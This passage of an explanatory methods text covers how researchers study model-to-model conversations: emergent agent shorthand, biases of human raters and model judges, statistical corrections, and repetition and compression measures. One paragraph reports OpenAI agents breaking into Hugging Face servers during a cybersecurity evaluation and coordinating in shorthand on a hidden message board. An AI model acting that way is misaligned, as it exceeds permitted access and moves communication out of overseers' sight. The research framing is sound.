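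Researchers can detect such differences by asking each model privately for its answer after every turn, as Brockers and colleagues did with opinions. A model whose private answer changes before its public one has been arguing for an answer it had already dropped, while a model that changes only its public answer is just going along with its partner.

This tests only the models' answers, but a follow-up question can help test their reasons. After the models have agreed on four turns in the circle puzzle, a researcher could ask each of them separately how many times the small circle turns if it rolls around the *inside* of the large one. Its centre then follows a circle with twice its own radius, so the answer is two. A model that has only learned to add one to the ratio will answer four again.

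Even a complete record of private reasoning might omit what determined the answer. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) makes a similar point about messages between agents, which can help explain how a group reached its answer if they are faithful and people can interpret them. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a step in the reasoning or in a message and letting the model continue. If the change never affects the rest of the answer, the step was probably not a reason for it.

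### When the language itself changes

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two small negotiation programs to divide up books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each program. The programs first learned from negotiations between people and then practised with each other. Their reward depended on the deal, not on the quality of their English. When both programs kept learning, they drifted into phrases such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". To prevent this, the researchers kept one program fixed while the other learned, but some news stories claimed that Facebook had shut down an AI with a secret language.

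Today's models can also develop shared vocabularies. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs in a game where players use an artificial language to refer to things, and found that usable vocabularies emerged.

GlossoGen, a platform Schmidt Sciences introduced in September 2026, tests this in more complicated tasks. In one task, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. One agent plays a stranger who can observe the alien's sounds and colours but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. Another plays a doctor who knows the medicine but depends on the stranger's reports, and the Veyru gets worse while they talk. Neither agent could save the patient alone, so conversation has an obvious advantage over a vote here.

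The agents began in plain English and shortened their messages over repeated rounds. According to a news report, *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), one instruction shrank from a full sentence to "@D8fB", and the other agent still acted on it correctly. Nobody had told the agents to use a code or given them a reason to hide their messages.

Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *GlossoGen*, identify three conditions that were essential for such languages to arise:

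- The agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently.
- They ran on strong models.
- They had a "postmortem" stage, in which they could agree on conventions.

The resulting languages were compositional, meaning that the parts of a message contribute to its meaning, and agents could form new expressions from existing parts. As an invented example, if "R3" means pressing the red side three times and "B2" means pressing the blue side twice, a partner can understand "B3" without having agreed on it.

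Once a language existed, new agents could learn it from use alone and took an active part in learning it. Even weaker models that couldn't have invented a language could learn an existing one. A single strong model could therefore introduce a language that a whole group goes on to use.

Schmidt Sciences also describes a case outside these experiments, in which a team of OpenAI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents shared their methods on a hidden message board, where they developed shorthand. This shows that such conventions can arise in less controlled settings, but one incident isn't enough to establish which of the three conditions mattered.

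Shorter messages don't necessarily mean better reasoning. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, several agents invent compact notations for solving problems, and the method keeps those that give correct answers with fewer tokens. The Veyru agents' shorthand has to convey the right instructions quickly, which is little evidence of whether the agents would reason better in it. Researchers could test this by giving the same pair the same task in plain English and in their shorthand, with enough time for both.

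Weaker models can learn a code by observing it, so a separate model might also be able to translate it for people. Researchers could check the translations by having this model write a new message in the code, predicting how the stranger should respond, and then sending it.

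## Biases of human raters and model judges

Deciding whether a conversation has drifted, or whether a model playing a customer still sounds like one, takes judgement in a way that checking a maths answer doesn't. Researchers use human readers or model judges for this. Both make systematic errors, which don't average out over more transcripts.

### What readers bring to a transcript

ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, mostly turned people's statements back into questions, yet some users felt that it understood them. The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its text is fluent. In a 2024 survey of 300 people in the United States by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two-thirds thought that ChatGPT had at least some capacity for conscious experience, and frequent users attributed more of this capacity to it. The survey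 measured how common this belief is, but it didn't vary the text, so it can't show that fluency causes the belief.

When one model in a conversation writes that it feels understood, the other usually agrees, which can make the claim more convincing to a reader. In self-play, this agreement is not independent confirmation, because both sides are the same model.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake and underrate what a speaker says once they know it is a machine. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and then gave them a reply labelled as coming from a person or from an AI. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when the reply was labelled as coming from an AI. A reader who knows that both speakers are models may similarly dismiss a good repair of a misunderstanding as imitation.

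A published excerpt shows only that something happened at least once. If a pattern occurs in 2% of conversations, a researcher who runs 200 has a 98% chance of getting an example to quote. The news article *The "Spiritual Bliss Attractor"* (Felton, 2025) quotes two messages from Claude Opus 4 that consist largely of spiral emoji. Most of the spirals in Anthropic's sample came from a single conversation, but a reader could easily take these messages as typical.

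What people read first also affects how they judge the rest. In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch read out a list of a person's traits, either from "intelligent" to "envious" or in reverse order. People formed a better impression of the person when "intelligent" came first. A rater who has just read Opus 4's exchanges of blank space will probably find Claude Mythos Preview's repeated farewells quite sober, but may find them bizarre after reading an ordinary chat.

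Labels can suggest an interpretation to raters before they read a transcript. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. The word "smashed" raised the estimates by about 7 miles an hour compared with "hit". The label "bliss" could influence raters in a similar way because it names a feeling, although Anthropic observed only thanks, symbols and short messages. Researchers could measure this influence by giving two groups of readers the same transcripts and definition, but calling the category "bliss" for one group and "type B" for the other.

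### How far readers agree

Two readers will agree on some transcripts by luck, so researchers usually report kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had three specialists compare 400 pairs of chatbot answers without knowing which models wrote them, and excluded one specialist under quality rules set in advance. The other two chose the same option (the first answer, the second or a tie) on 66.5% of the pairs. Their kappa was 0.482, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement. These were short answers, and 30-turn conversations are surely harder to compare.

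A high kappa would show that the category is clear enough for different people to apply it the same way, but it wouldn't prove that the readers are right, since two people who both fall for the ELIZA effect will agree.

### Position, length and tone

A model judge labels or scores a transcript against a rubric, a set of written criteria, or chooses the better of two texts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested how irrelevant changes affect such choices. They sent every original prompt twice to measure how often a judge changes its verdict when the prompt stays the same, and then counted only the changes beyond that rate.

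Position bias has nearly disappeared in five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024. However, many studies use other judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge, with GPT-OSS-120b the lowest and DeepSeek V3.1 the highest. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a strong preference for the second text in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost none in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

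Random indecision can't explain a judge reversing more than half its verdicts when the two answers swap places. If a judge picks answer A with probability p in either order, its two verdicts will differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. In Awuni and colleagues' panel of older open models, 55.4% of verdicts reversed, and for Gemma 2 the rate was 78.8%, so these judges must often have chosen an answer because of its position.

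A reversal is also a sign that the judge's first verdict may be unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges' first verdicts matched the reference on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping made no difference, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it reversed the verdict, which is about the rate expected by chance.

The evidence on length seems contradictory. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and play the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. All eight models then ranked all the answers and consultations from first to eighth. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, and the difference was nearly three places among consultations of four or more turns. But in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, all five judges from 2026 rated a better answer less favorably when it was padded.

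Padding adds words without content, but a doctor who writes twice as much may also ask more of the right questions. Ansari and colleagues measured an association and didn't lengthen any answers themselves. For conversations between models, it is safest to report length next to every score.

Emotional tone may matter more here than position or length. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and newer judges reacted to the change in tone at least as much as older ones. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would justify part of the reaction. But a judge comparing Opus 4's ecstatic conversations with GPT-5.2's planning sessions faces a far larger difference in tone than any in that experiment.

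### Judges that favour their own family

A judge that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best ones. Ansari and colleagues therefore kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

A positive number means the model ranks its own answer higher than the others do. The judges didn't know who had written each answer and saw the answers in random order.

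| Judge | Self-preference, single answers | Self-preference, consultations | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places | 0.89 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 0.75 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 18.8% |
| Average of all eight | 1.22 | 0.58 | Not reported |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. Qwen 3.8 27B also ranked its own weak answers higher than the other judges did, although counting only its wins doesn't show this bias.

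Some of this could happen without favouritism. A careless judge ranks answers inconsistently, so its average rankings drift towards the middle, which lifts answers that belong near the bottom, like Qwen's. A very good judge that also writes the best answers will rank them closer to first than less reliable judges do, which might explain Opus 5's ranking of its own answers. Neither explanation works for Sol, whose answers the other judges ranked in the middle. Doctors had not finished their blinded review, so the study doesn't show which judges were closer to expert opinion.

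*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether judges favor their own answers. It compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers an equally wrong answer from a similar model. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because a judge can also make mistakes on hard questions regardless of who wrote the answer.

Model judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. No model in Awuni and colleagues' panel judged its own text, but judges from all four families gave more support to answers from their own family than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

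Judges may favour text from related models because its wording is familiar. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, the judges assigned each token of a related model's text about twice the probability they assigned to an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference shrank the family effect by 61%. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rate one another's choices, which left no writing style to recognise. The preference disappeared after the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

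Self-preference returned when the choices were labelled. Judges gave an average of about 4.9 out of 7 to choices labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to those labelled "another language model", whether or not the labels were true. In Ansari and colleagues' study, however, revealing the models' real names slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places.

When a judge comes from the same model family as a speaker, its bias can be mistaken for the difference researchers want to measure. If a Claude model scores Claude pairs and GPT pairs, leniency towards Claude looks like a real difference between the pairs. In mixed-play, the judge may favour the speaker from its own family. It may also miss drift that consists of its family's habits, because that wording is typical of its own output. This last risk is an inference from studies of answer quality, but it fits the echoing study, in which GPT-4o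 both played customers and judged them, and flagged less echoing than three other judges did. GPT-4o may instead have used a narrower definition of echoing for all speakers.

### Rubrics and rating scales

A detailed rubric doesn't remove self-preference. Ansari and colleagues measured a bias of 1.22 places with their five criteria and 1.26 when they asked only for an overall ranking. Scores also depend on the rubric's scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as running it from −5 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the range, and detailed criteria didn't reduce these shifts.

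People react to such changes too. Jo and colleagues cite survey research from 1991 in which respondents avoided the lower half of a scale more when that half had negative numbers. The negative numbers apparently led them to read the bottom of the scale as the opposite of a quality rather than its absence. On a "warmth" scale from −5 to 5, a low score could likewise mean either coldness or just no warmth.

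*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions. Once the scores were converted back, judges disagreed with their original scores more than when they repeated the task unchanged, and every judge was affected to some degree. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicted judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric's text alone, without the response. This shows how much of a score the rubric's author can determine in advance, though it isn't necessarily a bias, because some criteria are easier to meet than others.

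### Ratings of social conversations

Most of these tests used single answers, but *SOTOPIA* (2023) compared human and model ratings of whole conversations. In each conversation, two characters with private goals had to bargain, keep secrets or stay friends. Crowdworkers rated 200 conversations on seven dimensions without knowing whether a person or a model played each character, and GPT-4 rated them using the same instructions. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

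| Dimension | Models playing | People playing |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching one's goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Material benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Effect on the relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | Not reported |

GPT-4 did best on questions that a transcript usually settles, such as whether the buyer got the chair for $80. It did much worse on believability, which is closer to what researchers want to know about a persona. The figure for secrets is low partly because nearly all the scores were the same, which makes a correlation hard to find. On a scale from −10 to 0, the models' average scores were between −0.07 and −0.14.

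Correlation also ignores a judge that is too generous to everyone, and GPT-4 tended to score higher than people did. The human raters agreed only moderately themselves, with a kappa of 0.503. (This version of kappa assumes that guessing raters would use all options equally often, so it isn't comparable with Awuni and colleagues' 0.482.)

These results for GPT-4 are now dated, but the follow-up, *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), found a problem that a better judge may only delay. The researchers trained models to earn high goal scores from GPT-4. Human ratings also rose, but GPT-4's rose faster, and the gap widened as training went on. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary transcripts therefore doesn't carry over to models trained on its scores.

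### One writer for both speakers

Readers can also misjudge a dialogue because they don't know how it was produced. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, used SOTOPIA's characters to compare two methods of generating dialogue. In one, a single model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote both sides of the dialogue. In the other, two copies of the model each played a character and knew only that character's private information. For each method, the researchers ran 450 conversations with GPT-3.5 and 450 with Mixtral.

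The single writer reached a deal in 94% of the bargaining dialogues, compared with 30% for the two separate speakers. When two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common, the single writer named the friend 13% of the way through on average, and the separate speakers 39% of the way through. The single writer could see both lists of friends, so it could make a character guess the right name, while a separate speaker would have had to search for it.

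Human readers found the single writer's dialogues more natural than those between separate speakers, probably in part because the separate speakers were long-winded. So a reader who judges social skill by how smoothly a conversation runs will prefer the single writer's version, even though its speakers didn't have to work anything out.

A third method helps explain the difference. Two speakers took their own turns but could see each other's goals and secrets. They did about as well as the single writer at finding the friend, which suggests that missing information was the obstacle in that task. They still did worse than the single writer at bargaining. A single writer can have both characters agree, but a speaker who knows the other side's price still has to get the other side to accept an offer.

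Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on the dialogues that a single model had written and had two copies of the trained model talk to each other. The copies closed 93% of the deals but barely improved at finding mutual friends. They had apparently learned to be agreeable rather than to negotiate. The models are old, so the percentages may no longer hold, but any study of simulated dialogue still needs to state whether one model wrote both parts.

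### Reducing the biases

To reduce bias, readers and judges should receive transcripts without model names or "self" and "other" labels and, where possible, without being told which condition each came from. Ding and colleagues did this in their study of coding sessions, where the judge saw only a question and its answer. Blinding alone won't stop a model from favouring its own kind of prose, though, because the style is still visible.

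A judge making pairwise comparisons should see each pair in both orders. If the verdict reverses, researchers usually record a tie. This cancels a pure preference for one position, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards whatever the judge could tell about that pair. Researchers should therefore publish the reversal rate with the result.

Several judges from different model families are better than one, and ideally none comes from the same family as the speakers. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes relative to a balanced panel. But Lukassen and colleagues found that largely the same prompts misled two different kinds of judge, so five judges that agree may provide much less evidence than five independent judges would.

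Agreement statistics for model judges need to be interpreted as carefully as those for human raters. Ding and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42 between judges but a correlation of 0.75, which suggests that the judges broadly agreed on which answers had drifted more but agreed less on exact scores. This level of agreement is adequate for ranking conditions but too weak for estimating what share of answers drifted. The same distinction applies to the flattery and agreement scores in Ko and Geiping's debates.

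### Correcting a judge with human labels

To state a share, researchers need people to label a random sample of the same transcripts. Suppose a judge flags 30% of 1,000 transcripts as drifted. The researchers draw 100 of them at random, on which the judge flagged 31, and blinded human readers flag 24. On this sample the judge flagged 7 points too many, so they subtract 7 points from its overall rate:

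corrected share = 0.30 − (0.31 − 0.24) = 0.23

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the sample is random. They give the 95% interval as

0.23 ± 1.96 × √(v<sub>d</sub> / 100 + v<sub>j</sub> / 1,000)

Here v<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the judge's labels, 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and v<sub>d</sub> is the variance of the difference between the judge's label and the human label on each transcript. The totals of 31 and 24 don't determine v<sub>d</sub>, because they don't show how many transcripts both the judge and the humans flagged. If D is the share of transcripts on which they disagreed, v<sub>d</sub> = D − 0.07².

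| Flagged by both | Only by the judge | Only by humans | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | 0 | 17% to 29% |
| 21 | 10 | 3 | 16% to 30% |
| 11 | 20 | 13 | 11% to 35% |

In the middle row, D is 0.13 and the margin is 7.5 points. The human labels alone would give 24%, with a margin of 8.4 points, so a judge that looked at 1,000 transcripts has improved the precision only slightly. In the bottom row it has made matters worse, and by this formula that happens as soon as judge and humans disagree on 17 or more of the 100. (The formula treats the 100 as separate from the 1,000. Here they are part of them, which makes the intervals a little too wide.)

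Another correction, described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), uses the judge's two error rates. In the middle row, the judge caught 21 of the 24 transcripts that humans flagged, a sensitivity of 0.875. It passed 66 of the other 76, a specificity of 0.868. The corrected share is

(0.30 + 0.868 − 1) / (0.875 + 0.868 − 1) ≈ 0.227

The two methods nearly agree here. Applying this formula to Luo and Laban's echoing annotations would show what share of their judge's flags were false alarms.

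*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with error rates measured on another model's answers can give wrong results. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. The smaller this number is, the more a mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, the number was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, reusing error rates led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. A study of several pairs of speakers therefore needs a labelled sample from each pair, and possibly separate samples from early and late turns.

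The corrected 23% still depends on human judgement, because it estimates the share of all 1,000 transcripts that these readers would have flagged under this rubric. The readers may flag 24 of the 100 if the rubric counts warm thanks as drift, but only 9 if it requires the speaker to abandon its task. The correction works equally well with either definition, so it can't help the researchers choose between them. They can at least publish the rubric with the labelled transcripts, including the ones on which readers disagreed, so that others can apply a different definition to the same text.

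## Measuring conversations without raters

A program can measure some features of a conversation without anyone's judgement. It can count how many of a speaker's phrases have appeared before, or check whether a booking went through, and it will give the same result every time. Choosing what to count and what to compare it with is the hard part.

### A farewell loop in four turns

Suppose two models are ending a conversation. One writes "Goodbye, my friend, and thank you for everything." The other replies "Goodbye, my friend, and thank you for listening." Each then repeats its own sentence, making four turns of eight words each.

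The simplest measure is exact repetition, the share of turns identical to an earlier turn. Here, two of the four turns are repeats, or 50%. A program that compared each turn only with the one just before it would find no repetition, because the two sentences alternate.

Near repetition allows for small changes:

similarity = 1 − (words changed, added or removed) / (words in the longer turn)

The first two turns differ in one word of eight, so their similarity is 0.875. With a cutoff of 0.8, three of the four turns count as repeats. Both measures would miss a pair that says goodbye in new words every time, though the embedding distances described earlier might catch it. Both would also flag a hotel clerk who reads a booking back to the guest, even though that repetition is useful.

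### Word-sequence overlap

Overlap measures look for shared phrases instead of matching whole turns:

overlap at turn t = (four-word sequences in turn t that also occur in turn t − 1) / (all four-word sequences in turn t)

An eight-word turn contains five such sequences. Four of those in the second farewell also occur in the first, so the overlap is 80%.

Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026), in *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, used a related measure on models that listen and speak at the same time. They ran these models for up to an hour and scored each model's own words in windows of 32:

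Seq-Rep-4 = 1 − (different four-word sequences) / (all four-word sequences)

The farewell loop is 32 words long. Read as one text, it has 29 four-word sequences, of which 12 are distinct and 17 are repeats, so it scores 17/29, or about 0.59. Kim and colleagues called a window repetitive if it scored 0.30 or higher. One window that scored 0.31 contained "you can just kind of get away" three times. They also required two repetitive windows in a row, with each window starting 16 words after the previous one, so our farewells would have to continue for six turns to count.

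The cutoff makes a large difference. In a subset of 20 runs, a model called Moshi counted as starting to repeat itself in 17 with a cutoff of 0.20, 14 with 0.30, and 11 with 0.40. The choice of text matters too. Across all 40 runs, Moshi's text output met the rule for repetition in 26, but transcripts of its speech met it in all 40.

A rule that suits one kind of text may fail on another. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied long private reasoning and counted an answer as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. If our two models exchanged only goodbyes for 30 turns, no run of 30 words would appear more than 14 times, so this rule would not count the conversation as looping.

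Some repetition is also normal. Earlier work cited in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) found that the longest repeated passage grows with the length of a text, and faster in human language than in random sequences. A long conversation will therefore contain longer repeats than a short one even if neither model is stuck in a loop.

### Compression

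A compression program shortens a text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. In a toy version, each new word takes up one unit. A reference takes up two units however long the passage is, one for how far back the earlier passage starts and one for its length.

| Part of the farewell loop | Cost in units |
|---|---|
| Turn 1: eight new words | 8 |
| Turn 2: seven copied words and one new word | 3 |
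| Turns 3 and 4: sixteen copied words | 2 |

The compression ratio is

ratio = original size / compressed size

which gives 32/13, or about 2.5. If the models carry on to turn 30, the last copying instruction can cover all the extra turns, and the ratio becomes 240/13, or about 18.5. The loop is no tighter than before, only longer. Real programs such as gzip work on characters and limit the length of each copy, but their ratios also rise when a loop continues.

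*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) warns that such scores aren't comparable between texts of different lengths. Among six models that summarised news articles, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest ratio, 2.72. After the researchers cut all the summaries of an article to the same length, StableLM's ratio was 2.39 and Llama 2 had the highest, 2.96.

*SPA* (2026), a study of training text, cuts every text to exactly 100 words so that lengths match. Doing this with conversations would be a mistake because they tend to loop near the end, which the cut would remove. It is better to compare windows of equal size, such as the last 500 words of every conversation.

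Researchers also define the ratio in opposite ways. A high ratio means more repetition in the formula above, but a low one does in *SPA* and *LoopGuard* (2026). The text of *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* describes the inverse of the ratio in its own formula. In addition to compression, *LoopGuard* requires a low share of different words (9 of 32 in the farewell loop, or 0.28) and an output close to the maximum length.

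### The February compression table

A reader of the February 2026 survey of models from several developers compressed its published conversation files with a program called Brotli. These are some of the ratios, with high values meaning more repetition:

| Speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Trinity Large with itself | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with itself | 34.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast with itself, two files | 12.5 and 15.5 |
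| Claude Opus 4.5 with itself | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with itself, two files | 10.9 and 11.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 8B with itself | 1.2 |

The top of the table matches the transcripts, where Trinity Large often repeated itself word for word. The lower part is much less reliable. Sonnet and Grok ended up sending each other the same symbols, yet in the table their file looks far less repetitive than Opus 4.5's, even though Opus 4.5 got stuck less than most models.

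All six files from mixed pairs have ratios below 4, and all the self-play files except Llama 3.3 8B's have ratios above 9. Such a clear gap may come from how the files were assembled. They contain labels and formatting as well as conversation, and some may store the same text more than once. The ratio of 1.2 is so low that the file may contain hardly any conversation.

The ratios vary even between files from the same model. Four files that apparently come from one Olmo checkpoint have ratios of 17, 24, 43 and 54. The reader called the method a crude heuristic, but it is good enough for finding the most extreme loops. Ranking the other models would require extracting the messages and compressing equal amounts of text from each conversation.

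### New information and predictability

The same idea can show when a conversation runs dry. If C is the compressed size, then

new information at turn t = C(first t turns) − C(first t − 1 turns)

With the toy compressor, the four farewells add 8, 3, 2 and 0 units. But random letters would score better than a good argument because a compressor can't predict them, so a pair that starts producing word salad, as Grok did, could appear to be full of ideas.

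Token entropy measures how undecided a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token i. Suppose a model has written "thank you for" and gives "everything" and "listening" a 50% probability each. With natural logarithms, H is 0.69. If repetition makes one of them 99% likely, H falls to 0.06.

Low entropy alone doesn't show that a model is in a loop, because reciting the alphabet can produce equally low entropy. In Kim and colleagues' examples, entropy separated readable speech (0.07 to 0.16) from gibberish (3.4 to 6.5) well, but the readable speech was predictable. The measure also requires the model's probabilities, which many developers don't release.

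Some researchers instead use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a second language model, like the surprisal measured in stories. In the same examples, the gibberish had perplexities of 3 to 5 and the readable speech had 19 to 86. The gibberish consisted of repeated short words, which are easy to predict. A low perplexity can therefore mean either fluent writing or a complete breakdown.

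### Persona probes

A persona can fade without any repetition, which is why researchers use the probe questions described earlier. A short program can score the answers if the persona is as simple as speaking French, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, but few personas are so easy to check. Luo and Laban used the cosine distance between embeddings:

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A<sub>0</sub>), E(A<sub>t</sub>))

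Here E(A<sub>0</sub>) is the embedding of the answer given before the conversation, and E(A<sub>t</sub>) is the embedding of the answer at turn t. A similarity of 0.85 means a drift of 0.15.

Relabelling the history, which stopped the echoing in their experiment, lowered this drift by 0.006 to 0.042. It is hard to say whether that is a large reduction. A useful comparison would be the distance between a model's answers to two wordings of the same question before the conversation starts.

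*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also checks whether a speaker contradicts itself by comparing each line with every earlier line and keeping the worst match. A model judge makes these comparisons, so the scores need the same correction against human labels as any other judge's.

Probes also depend on what a model reports about itself. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that assigned personas showed up reliably in models' descriptions of their personality but not in their behaviour on tasks. For example, a model playing a thrifty customer might describe itself as thrifty even after agreeing to pay $40 for breakfast.

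### Task success

The success rate is the number of completed tasks divided by the number attempted. In a negotiation, it hides how good the deal was, so a researcher can also calculate the buyer's share of the possible gain:

buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's lowest price)

If the buyer can pay $150 and the seller would accept $110, a price of $140 gives the buyer 25% of the $40 gain and a price of $115 gives 87.5%. The success rate counts both equally as bookings.

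It also counts every failed negotiation against the negotiators. In Zhou and colleagues' bargaining conversations, separate speakers tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely. Leaving is correct if the seller's lowest price is above the buyer's limit, so a test should include some cases like this and count a polite exit as success. Even a good deal doesn't show that the buyer inferred anything about the seller. Showing that requires something like the hidden-key control.

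### Scoring chatbots by having them talk to themselves

The idea of evaluating a chatbot through self-play predates today's models. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues argued that judging single replies misses the most common faults. One of their chatbots answered an insult with "i'm sorry", which seems reasonable as a single reply, but it kept apologising throughout a conversation.

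They built twelve chatbots from small neural networks, trained on film dialogue or Reddit. People chatted with each one and rated it. Each chatbot then held 100 conversations with itself, ten turns long. The researchers measured features such as emotional tone, the similarity of neighbouring messages and the use of questions, and added them up:

score = λ<sub>0</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub>M<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>M<sub>2</sub> + …

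Each M is a measure, and the λs are weights chosen to predict the human ratings. The researchers scored each chatbot using weights fitted without that chatbot's conversations. The scores correlated with people's ratings of quality at above 0.7, while earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5. With only twelve chatbots, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Weights from 2019 probably don't suit current models, which have different faults. A farewell loop could score well on two of these measures because its messages are warm and each is very similar to the next. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also warned against training a chatbot to raise its self-play score. They suggested calculating the score from conversations with an outside partner or a fixed copy of the chatbot.

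### What to compare a number with

If 40% of a model's conversations end in loops, we still don't know whether the partner, the task or the opening line is responsible. Each of these comparisons removes one possible explanation:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| One model writes both parts | The model writes dialogue like this even without a second speaker |
| The partner follows a script | The model does this whatever its partner replies |
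| Turns shuffled between conversations | The speakers only share a topic and a style |
| Human pairs do the same task | The task would make anyone talk like this |
| Several random seeds and prompt wordings | The result comes from chance or from one opening |

A single writer also sees both sides' private information, so negotiation experiments need another comparison, in which separate speakers can see each other's goals, as in Zhou and colleagues' study.

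Kim and colleagues paired the models with a recording of a person, which gave every model the same input but couldn't react, and with a live partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a synthetic voice. Moshi and a similar model, PersonaPlex, fell into gibberish in every run with the recording and in at least 97.5% of runs with the live partner, so this failure didn't require a partner that reacts.

A researcher can shuffle turns by pairing each message with a reply from the same point in another conversation on the same topic. If real replies share 30% of their four-word sequences with the message before them and shuffled replies share 25%, most of the overlap doesn't come from answering the partner. Luo and Laban did a similar test by shuffling persona labels. With the real labels, the nearest conversation in the embedding space had the same persona for 50–99% of conversations, depending on the models.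 After shuffling, this fell to 2%.

Human pairs compared with the models need the same conditions, including the instruction to keep talking. Two people who must exchange 30 messages after running out of things to say might also trade goodbyes and emoji.

Seed prompts should differ in more than vocabulary. All five in the February survey invited the models to explore freely. One reader found them "vaguely hippie-ish" and proposed a clinical opening that simply tells the models they are in a test of what they generate in a loop.

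### Forty loops against twenty-two

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether giving two models a task reduces looping. Two copies of a model talk 100 times with an open invitation, and 100 times with instructions to plan a weekend trip on a fixed budget. Every conversation lasts 30 turns.

The researcher defines a loop before running anything. A turn counts as a repeat if at least 80% of its four-word sequences occur in the previous four turns. A turn of fewer than four words, including an emoji or a blank message, counts if it is identical to one of those four turns. Six repeats in a row make a loop. The researcher also decides to publish results for cutoffs of 70% and 90%.

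The program finds loops in 40 of the open conversations and 22 of the trip conversations. The difference, with its 95% interval, is

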